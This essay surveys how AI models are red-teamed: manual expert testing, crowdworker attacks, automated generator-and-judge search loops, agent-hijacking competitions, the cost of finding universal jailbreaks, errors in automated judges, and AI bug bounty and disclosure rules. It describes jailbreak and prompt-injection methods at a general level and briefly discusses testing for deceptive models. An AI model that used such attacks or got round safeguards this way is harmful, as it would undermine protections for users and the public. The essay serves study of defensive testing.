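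The evidence on organisations is suggestive but limited. Ren and colleagues spoke to 17 people in one country, some of whom recruited the others. More than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience. Most of the interviews that Singh and colleagues quote took place in 2023. Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies chose to publish. These studies show that the pressures exist and how they work, but not how common they are at the companies that build the most capable models today.

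The obvious response is to bring in outside testers and publish what they tested. Outside testers have no colleagues on the defending team and no product launch to protect, and they may think of risks that the company had not considered. But Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep inside teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams that might recommend it often have no power to block it. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent outsiders from telling anyone else. The researchers want developers to list the significant risks that they knowingly did not test. Such a list would take little effort and reveal nothing useful for attacking the model, and it would let a hospital, for example, see that nobody had tested the uses it had in mind. The list would omit risks that nobody thought of, so it works best alongside outside testing.

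### What would tell these positions apart

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could collect, though some are easier to collect than others.

- Whether separate teams find the same faults. In Anderson's example, two teams of Brian's size would each find about 10,000 bugs in a year and have only about 100 in common. If teams that use different methods on the same AI model mostly report the same serious faults, there are probably fewer of them, or they are easier to find, than his example suggests. Agreement between teams with the same tools and training would mean much less.

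- Whether faults become harder to find as developers repair them. If repairs remove whole families, each round of testing should need more effort to find the next serious fault. If the effort stays the same round after round, developers are probably fixing single cases.

- Whether failures discovered after release were new. Some will already be in the developer's own test reports, which is a failure to repair. Others will be fresh examples of a kind that the testers were looking for, which suggests that they needed more time or better methods. A failure of a kind that nobody had thought to test supports the complaint about organisations, and more hours of the same testing would not have helped.

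- Whether deception shows up early and clumsily. The optimists expect weaker models to be caught hiding things before stronger ones can do it well. A capable model that deceived people in a serious way, when its predecessors had shown no sign of it, would count heavily against them. Years without any sign would not settle the matter, because a safe system and a perfect deceiver would produce the same record. Experiments with models that researchers have trained to deceive are more informative, particularly if the people looking for the deception don't know which models have it.

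- Whether bad results change anything. If developers delay releases, redesign products or withdraw features because of what testers found, the testing is more than a stamp of approval. Outsiders can check this only if developers publish what they found before release as well as what they did about it.

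## How testers search for failures and what the search costs

In Anderson's example, an hour of testing is worth the same whoever does it, so Brian's only advantage over Paddy is that he has more hours. Testers of AI systems also differ greatly in how effective their attacks are. In a comparison that the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in July 2026, attacks assembled by an experienced tester were 12 times as likely to work on one model as attacks that a program assembled at random from the same parts. The effort needed to find a fault therefore depends heavily on who or what directs the search.

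Testers mostly search for failures by hand, by using software that generates and scores attempts, or by opening the target to a crowd. Many projects mix these methods.

### Experts working by hand

An expert exercise usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a failure, how, and what harm would follow. Microsoft's red team, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, specifies the system, the person the testers are imitating, that person's techniques, the weakness behind the failure and the resulting harm. The person doesn't have to be an attacker. In one operation, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including some who were grieving and some who talked about harming themselves.

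The team starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it, because testers who start from a favourite attack may find something that doesn't matter in practice. It also considers what the model can do. Testing a small model with encoded harmful instructions wastes time if the model can't decode them, but a larger model may need the test. The setting matters too, because a model can do more damage when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write a story.

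Some testers get only the access a customer has, while others get more. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) describes private exercises run by Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these exercises, vetted testers who have signed confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models without their safeguards. Attacks that calculate how each change to the input would affect the answer typically need the model's weights, which most commercial developers don't provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple methods first, because real attackers prefer them and they often work just as well.

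The tester makes an attempt, reads the answer and decides what to try next. Much of the skill is in combining weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers used a series of handwritten prompt injections to extract users' private data. In another, they connected a jailbroken model to ordinary speech software to build an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Someone who tested only the model's written answers could easily have underestimated that risk.

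Finally, somebody has to grade the answers. Microsoft's team uses a language model for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, and brings in specialists for fields like medicine. It then reports its findings to the product team, which is responsible for fixing the problems.

This method mostly takes skilled people's time. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the company's first public contest, which opened in September 2024, contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson says developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

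Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, describes the same trend in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave after the team's work on OpenAI's GPT-5. He reports that the team jailbroke every frontier model it tested, though dedicated engineering had made the attacks significantly harder. He defines a universal jailbreak as a method that consistently produces accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would need. This definition is more practical than a percentage of test questions, but it makes results harder to compare with other people's.

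### What a crowd of beginners found in 2022

Human testers don't have to be experts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers chose their own topics and typically exchanged one to four messages with the model. At each turn they saw two answers, which gave them twice as many chances of getting a bad one, and picked the more harmful. Their choices also gave Anthropic data for training a model to score harmlessness.

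The result was the dataset of 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. At those rates, wages for the whole set would have been roughly $58,000 to $74,000, though a few workers earned an hourly rate instead. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks.

The researchers compared models of three sizes and four types, including one type with no added safety measures. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. Models that generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful were the hardest to break at every size, but they tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

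The total number of attacks is a poor measure of how many faults the models had. Nearly half the attacks, 17,739, targeted one model because Anthropic wanted the data for training. The workers also rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers let them decide what counted as harmful.

### Programs that generate and score attempts

Automated red-teaming replaces the worker with a loop:

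1. A generator, usually a language model, writes an attempt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge, which may be another model or a simple program, scores the answer.
4. The score steers the next attempts towards whatever worked.
5. A diversity term penalises attempts that are too much alike, so that the generator doesn't repeat one success indefinitely.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind searched for offensive replies from its Gopher chatbot. The researchers first had a language model write 500,000 questions without any feedback. A separate classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, offensive. The researchers then trained the question generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. To preserve variety, they also penalized it for drifting too far from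 how it wrote before this training. The penalty had a weight of α and the reward 1 − α.

The success rate was highest with α at 0.3, when the chatbot gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of the questions contained the same word. The generator was repeating one approach, so its success rate was a poor guide to how many different faults the chatbot had. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

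People and programs also found different failures. Among the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained generator and at most 19% of those from the trained ones. The program was better at finding innocent questions that drew offensive answers, and ordinary users are more likely to ask such questions. It also found replies that leaked private training data or gave out real phone numbers as the chatbot's own. Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to manual testing and did not expect it to find every serious oversight.

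Later systems search more deliberately. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a group at Purdue University built to test AI coding assistants. The system starts with a map of requests a programmer might make, sorted by features such as the type of bug and the kind of software. It then looks for borderline requests on the map, where strong models and code-checking tools disagree about what is safe. When an attempt on the target succeeds, the system raises its estimate of the risk for the whole class of similar requests and tries more of them. When the target refuses, the system looks for errors in the target's stated reasons and adjusts the request to exploit them.

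The Purdue group used this system in a tournament against assistants that other teams had hardened. In the previous round, the group had used a simpler program that concentrated on whichever handwritten categories of prompt were working. On a task about security advice, one assistant failed on only 22% of attempts in that round, but on more than 90% with the new search.

The comparison is imperfect because the assistants were anonymous, so the group matched them by the wording of their refusals, and the defending team may have changed its system between rounds. On a different task, writing secure code, the group's success rate against the same assistant fell by about 20%, which the group attributed mainly to mistakes by its own judge. Still, the jump from 22% to over 90% is large, and anyone who had relied on the earlier round would have badly misjudged that assistant's ability to refuse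 dangerous requests for security advice.

Part of the improvement was speed. In a simulation, the new way of choosing requests did better than the old one over the first 100 to 300 conversations, but with more conversations both found the same weak points. The simulation had only 30 types of prompt, so the slower search was bound to catch up. When the variety of requests is unlimited, a slow search may never reach the faults that a faster one finds early.

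Defences that passed fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later public competition, notes that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks. Xu and colleagues rebuilt 17 published attacks and found that the latest defences, including their own, stopped them easily, so a developer who ran only those 17 could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

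### Open competitions

In a competition, the organisers build the targets, define what counts as a success and offer prizes, and the entrants devise the attacks. Gray Swan ran one for AI agents from March 8 to April 6, 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its 44 scenarios. Each gave the agent a policy to follow and simulated tools, such as access to medical records or a shop. The entrants, who didn't know which model they were attacking, tried to make the agent break the policy. New scenarios appeared in four weekly waves.

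Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers had chosen. The organisers report a higher success rate, 12.7%, because they count sessions, each of which could include many attempts. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that entrants typed into the chat.

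The prizes came to $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success. Few developers could hire testers at that price, but it leaves out the cost of building and running the contest, and the prizes hardly paid for the entrants' time. The cost per separate fault is also higher than the cost per success, because several successes can exploit the same fault. The organisers gave prizes for the total number of successes as well as for speed and for being first, so an entrant with one effective attack had a reason to reuse it widely. They found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked across at least five target behaviours and two models. One template produced violations for 58% of all the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

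Attacks also transferred between models. Those that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. The organisers ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models violated their policies for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and most were close to 100% with ten. A contest can therefore reveal weaknesses in models that weren't part of it. Because attacks transfer, two developers who each find a successful attack may have found the same weakness.

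OpenAI's o3 joined late in the contest, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. Entrants had presumably become better at attacking by then. If so, a model's measured robustness depends partly on when testers attack it.

The models in that contest are now old, and contests have become harder to enter. On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its competition site, the Arena, with a contest on attacks hidden in content that an agent reads. Kahn reports that the contest has $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios every week until November 2. The best contestant on the original site was a Melbourne lawyer skilled at tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes much more technical skill. Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The site's online community has about 15,000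 members, but he says it would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep people interested.

Fredrikson sells testing, so he has some incentive to describe skilled testers as scarce. But with a larger prize fund and fewer capable entrants, each useful finding will probably cost more than it did in 2025. The relaunched Arena is meant to widen the pool of testers with beginner challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing for those who do well.

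### One kit of attacks, chosen in two ways

These contests and exercises differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the choice of attacks matters. FAR.AI's comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), makes this easier to judge because it varied the attacks and kept most other things the same. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A complete attack combines several techniques, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations.

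A program picked 1,000 of these combinations at random. A single experienced red-teamer then put together another 500, using only techniques that usually worked. Both sets covered the same 23 basic strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't concentrate on the best one.

The team ran all 1,500 attacks on each model in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it tested in stages. It first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per area and dropped it from any area where it succeeded on fewer than half. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests with the same cut-off, and then tried those that passed on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one area. The last column of the table shows universal jailbreaks as a share of the attacks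 tried.

| Model | Choice of attacks | Attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Yield per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | random | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | expert | 500 | 385 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | random | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | expert | 500 | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | both | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
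| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | both | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |

The expert's attacks worked about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly half of the expert's attacks on Gemini worked, so a tester using them would need about two tries on average to find a universal jailbreak. A tester who picked attacks at random would need about 56, and one with time for only 50 would have a 40% chance of finding none.

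Random search showed where the models were weak more reliably than how weak they were. Across the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five areas, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both ranked the combinations in almost the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but didn't find new kinds of weakness. That seems right, but the expert chose from the same 67 techniques as the program, so the experiment doesn't show what the expert might have invented. It also doesn't show whether another expert would have done as well.

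The attacks were also static, meaning that nobody changed them in response to the target's answers. The team left out adaptive methods because they are expensive to run at this scale, although they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cover only ready-made combinations of mostly public techniques, and they do not rule out a universal jailbreak found another way.

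### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI puts the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages are the team's spending divided by the number of finds, so they imply total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. For the two models that withstood every attack, the report gives a figure of more than $14,200, which is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend with the same method, assuming a universal jailbreak exists.

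FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average cost of $24 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area. The full report also estimates what an attacker would pay to find a single reliable jailbreak in that area, which is $206 with a quick screening of each candidate and $954 without it. The average is lower because it counts near-duplicates as separate finds. The other two estimates discount near-duplicates and include about a hundred requests to confirm that the jailbreak is reliable. The ranking of the models is the same under all three estimates.

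All of these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They cover the price of sending requests to the model but leave out the expert's time and the work of collecting 67 techniques and writing the test questions. This makes them useful for comparing models but not for estimating what a red team would cost a developer. Even so, a few thousand dollars for a thousand attacks is very little for a company that can afford to train a model. This supports the optimists' claim that provoking failures is cheap, at least for chatbots with poor defences and failures that testers already know how to look for.

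Testing may not remain cheap as defences improve. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated work on several layers of defence. Davies describes a similar process at the UK institute, whose team found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reported them and worked with the companies on the fixes. He says attacks have become more sophisticated as the defences have improved. Each round of repairs removes the faults that are easiest to find, so the next ones should cost more to find. A developer that keeps its testing budget constant will then find fewer faults each year, which could mean that the model is safer, that the search is too small, or both.

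### People and programs

Programs are better than people at volume and repetition. A person writing 100 questions a day would need almost 14 years to match the half-million that Perez and colleagues generated. Programs can also rerun the same attacks on a new version. When FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 two weeks after Grok 4.3, none of the ten expert attacks that had been universal jailbreaks in biology still worked on the new model. The other four areas had about as many universal jailbreaks as before or more, which a test limited to biological weapons would have missed.

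People are better at deciding what to look for. Microsoft's testers had to work out what a harmful reply to a grieving user would be, because no existing test covered it. Even the automated systems rely on this judgement. FAR.AI's program combined techniques that people had invented. Xu and colleagues had to write the upper levels of their map by hand, because language models produced too many or too few categories and sometimes left out important ones.

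In these examples, it is probably most productive for an expert to choose the direction and a program to do the repetitive work. But this doesn't remove the shortage of experts, and an automated search has the same blind spots as the people who designed it, however many times it runs.

### When the judge is wrong

Every method needs a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Large-scale testing nearly always uses a language model for this, and the model's mistakes affect both the results and the search.

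FAR.AI used a small OpenAI model to give each answer three scores, for whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. This is more careful than judging an answer by its opening, since a model may apologise and then give the dangerous details, or agree and then give nothing useful. To check the scores, the team's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that the automated scoring had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers.

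Those errors make weak models look safer than they are and strong models look less safe. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and half are real failures. The judge will report about 38,200 of the 50,000 failures and add 1,150 false alarms, so the total falls well short of the true count. If only 100 of the answers are real failures, the judge will report about 76 of them and add nearly 2,300 false alarms. The reported failure rate will then be more than 20 times the true rate, and 97% of the reported failures will be false alarms. With these error rates, the judge overstates the failure rate of any model that fails less than about 9% of the time and understates it above that.

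A universal jailbreak has to succeed on many requests, so successes that the judge misses have a larger effect. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests, on average, to score 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, as the team suggests. In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so an attack that worked every time would average only about 67% and fail the test. This might help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, even on the weak models. But ten of the expert's attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, so the misses must fall more heavily on some attacks than on others, and they can't be the whole explanation.

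In an automated search, the judge's scores also determine what the generator tries next. If the judge wrongly rewards a harmless answer, the generator will make more attempts that produce similar harmless answers. If it misses a real failure, the generator will move away from an approach that worked. Running the search for longer makes both problems worse. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold at which the judge counts an answer as harmful, which catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms, and having people or other classifiers check the answers it flags.

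Human testers have the same problem when a program scores their attempts. In the 2025 agent competition, an automated judge gave entrants immediate feedback, and they could appeal to human experts. Entrants had reason to appeal when the judge missed a success, but nobody had reason to appeal when it credited one by mistake. The organisers used a stricter judge to filter the attacks for their later benchmark, which should have removed some of those errors, but the headline total of 62,000 successes predates that filtering.

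The judge's error rate is hard to measure on well-defended models. FAR.AI's staff checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks among them, so the 23.6% comes entirely from answers by Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge could miss the rare jailbreaks of better-defended models more often than that if they look different, perhaps because the dangerous content is partial or disguised.

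## What bug bounties pay for and what they leave out

A company pays hired red-teamers for their time whether or not they find anything, but a bug bounty pays outsiders only for faults that the company accepts. Because outsiders earn nothing for searches that fail, they will mostly look for faults that qualify for a reward, and much of what they find will depend on the bounty's rules.

### How the rules select failures

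In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got past GPT-5.5's biological safeguards and made the model answer five biological safety questions (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. Only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, counted. OpenAI invited testers from a vetted list, reviewed applications from others, and required everyone to keep all prompts, answers and findings confidential.

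Each of these conditions excluded some failures. A jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT but not in Codex fell outside the offer. A jailbreak that got the model to answer only four of the five questions earned nothing unless OpenAI chose to make a smaller award, though a real attacker might need only one answer. An attacker can also use a different prompt for each question. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 bounty offered $10,000 to the first team to get every question answered this way, but the GPT-5.5 rules set no fixed prize for it.

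Requiring an answer to every question is also stricter than FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If each question were an independent trial, an attack that just met that threshold would get answers to all five of OpenAI's questions in one pass about 24% of the time, and to all ten questions in the GPT-5 bounty about 6% of the time. A bounty could therefore go unclaimed even if people had found jailbreaks that FAR.AI would call universal.

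Many programmes also require a fault to be reproducible. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it asked for reports of prompt injections that make a user's agent leak data or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. This requirement helps engineers, who can hardly repair a fault they can't reproduce, or tell whether the repair worked. But if hidden text on a web page takes over one visiting agent in 100, and 10,000 agents read the page, the attack will succeed about 100 times and still fall far short of the 50% threshold.

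*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high. It also quotes a more lenient programme rule, which accepts less reliable attacks if the effects are serious and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. It is unclear how OpenAI reconciles the two rules. Even the lenient one would do little to uncover very rare failures in ordinary use, because few outsiders would run a million tasks for a chance at a reward.

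OpenAI prefers faults that it knows how to fix. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward of $7,500 goes to reports that describe a serious, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps or mitigations. For faults outside its listed categories, OpenAI asks for a direct path to user harm and a definite remedy. These requirements keep out vague complaints, but they also discourage reports of weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, which may matter most.

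Testers' costs also affect whether a bounty is worth pursuing. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost more than $14,200 in requests. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty an ongoing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Someone who used FAR.AI's method and paid for every request would need at least a 28% chance of winning to break even on average, compared with 57% under the old reward. Experts would search more efficiently but would also want to be paid for their time. Anthropic removes part of the cost by giving accepted testers free access to a copy of its latest model, with the same classifiers as the public version.

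### Which programmes accept jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The programme is closed, and only accepted testers see the questions. Anthropic decides the amount at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. An earlier version paid at most $15,000.

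Anthropic also has an open programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe it as unpaid but much less restrictive. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have.

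| Programme | What it accepts | Who can take part | Top reward | Publishing findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology bounty | one prompt that answers all five questions | vetted applicants | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July 2026 | only with OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | harmful actions by agents and some other abuse, but not general jailbreaks | the public, by application | $7,500 | no terms in the announcement |
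| Anthropic, closed biology programme | universal jailbreaks that beat its classifiers | vetted applicants | $35,000 | only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, open cyber programme | cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | anyone | none | allowed once Anthropic agrees the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | no jailbreaks | does not apply | none for jailbreaks | does not apply |

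Google pays for reports of some faults in AI products. The forum essay lists agents that take harmful actions, leaks of users' private information and theft of a model's weights, with a maximum reward of $20,000. It says Google excludes hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

Rewards for ordinary security flaws are much larger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rewards for vulnerabilities in its software in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The $172,000 is an illustration, and no one has received that sum, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account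 with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

Typical payments are far below these maximums. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, DIGIT, a technology news site, found that it had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $590.95. By the time of the forum essay, the safety programme had rewarded six reports, and its recent average had fallen to $250, the minimum. The essay's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's agents are already fairly robust. But few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may reject too many reports. We can't tell which explanation is right from six rewards without knowing how many people searched and what OpenAI turned down.

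### Two hundred reports in two days

A bounty at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 had much looser rules, and the organisers' paper, *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), describes what went wrong. The 495 participants tried to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. That is $37 per report, not counting the work of a panel of judges over two days.

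The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. They deliberately made unachievable claims in the documentation so that people would have something to contradict. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a companion safety classifier called WildGuard would stop harmful uses. A report had to show that the problem was important, that the evidence supported it and that the behaviour contradicted the documentation.

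This definition includes failures that no attacker caused. McGregor and colleagues had in mind the lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had exploited a vulnerability, but the lawyers, their clients and the court were all harmed. Most bounties have no category for such a failure.

Most participants at the hacker conference still tried to get past the safeguards. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports showed one bad answer rather than a systematic fault. If a filter's makers claim that it stops 98% of harmful requests, they would expect one miss in 50 attempts, but ten misses would contradict their claim. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so a participant couldn't report ten misses and hide a thousand attempts that the filter had stopped.

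The hackers were used to proving a vulnerability with one working example, and some were frustrated at having to show a systematic failure. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 bounties for systematic failures. But participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, and they sent in so many that the judges had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer objected to the original standard and then to the new restriction. After several talks with the judges, he learned to build a systematic case and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. He left with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

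While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier than a fixed refusal would have. The participants couldn't see this arrangement, so many of their reports were about the connection between the two models rather than either model alone.

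The judges also had to decide what was harmful, which sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information and sometimes on the law or customs of a particular country. They could consult legal and other experts, but McGregor and colleagues suspect that the judges managed partly because the hackers all had similar backgrounds. A bounty open to doctors, teachers and lawyers would produce more varied reports and need more kinds of expert to judge them.

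One participant from a different background, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation implied that OLMo could give legal advice. The researcher showed that it readily did so, sometimes with errors and invented facts, and the organisers changed the documentation to exclude that use. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, because the model could still give legal advice and many users never read the documentation. But the finding is a good argument for admitting different kinds of people, because the hackers could have spent two more days on jailbreaks without noticing the problem.

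### Why software bounties are an imperfect model

Engineers can usually trace a reported software vulnerability to a cause in the code, which makes it possible to count faults and divide up the money. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty rewards only the first reproducible report of a vulnerability, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Its closed programme for jailbreaks pays for "novel" ones, but often nobody knows exactly why a jailbreak works, so Anthropic, which would pay the reward, has to judge whether a reworded attack is new.

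OpenAI launched its first public bug bounty, for security flaws, in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that the company asked people to send model safety issues through a separate form, because investigating them took a lot of specialist research. The 2026 programmes accept some of these issues, but mostly those that resemble software vulnerabilities, with a clear test for success and a result that engineers can reproduce.

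Checking reports takes a lot of work, even for software. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. A software company can at least demand a working demonstration and run it, but with a biological jailbreak, a specialist has to read the answer to decide whether it is accurate and dangerous. The answer may also be dangerous to store or share, which gives companies a reason to admit only people they trust to their bounties.

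Vetting can also exclude useful testers. Testers who all know the same techniques will mostly find the same failures, and only the first to find each one will earn the reward. Newcomers add more when they bring a different idea of what could go wrong, as the policy researcher did, but people with no record in biology or red-teaming are the least likely to pass vetting. A company could let anyone try harmless versions of its test questions and admit those who succeed. The forum essay suggests a similar trial environment.

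Fixes for AI models can also be narrower than fixes for conventional software. A classifier trained to block a reported jailbreak may miss a slightly altered version, so the number of paid reports could overstate how much safer a model has become.

### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Companies have no common standard for grading jailbreaks, so one company may consider a report critical while another has little interest in it. In mid-2026, when Anthropic restored public access to Claude Fable 5, it published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on it with Anthropic.

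A reviewer scores four things and adds them up:

- How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answer is not at all, the jailbreak goes straight to level 0.
- How many different hacking tasks it works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 here.
- How little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

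Reviewers may raise the total, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. This partly addresses the worry that companies will play down embarrassing findings, though company staff still choose the scores that go into the total.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, since the scenario assumes that no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would drop to level 0. The score is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone repairing the safeguard, because other models can now do the same thing.

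The last score, which measures how easily attackers could get a technique, could encourage researchers to publish jailbreaks. A technique that a trusted person has kept confidential can score 0, while one that is already public gets the full score, so publishing a jailbreak would raise its official severity. This matters little while the open cyber programme pays nothing, but a bounty based on the total score would have to exclude this one to avoid paying more for reckless disclosure.

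### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outsiders who find a dangerous jailbreak have no good way to report it. In most cases no official channel exists, and where one does, the company usually requires a confidentiality agreement and grades its own failures by an unpublished rubric. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. At Google, they found that users could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but couldn't describe the jailbreak that produced the answer.

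Both writers have an interest here, since Gleave's organisation tests models and Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself. But the companies' documents confirm the main complaint about secrecy. Anthropic's closed programme forbids people to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed, and OpenAI's biology bounty makes all findings confidential. The complaint about channels is a little too broad, because Anthropic's security policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks outside its programmes, although it doesn't promise payment or a decision.

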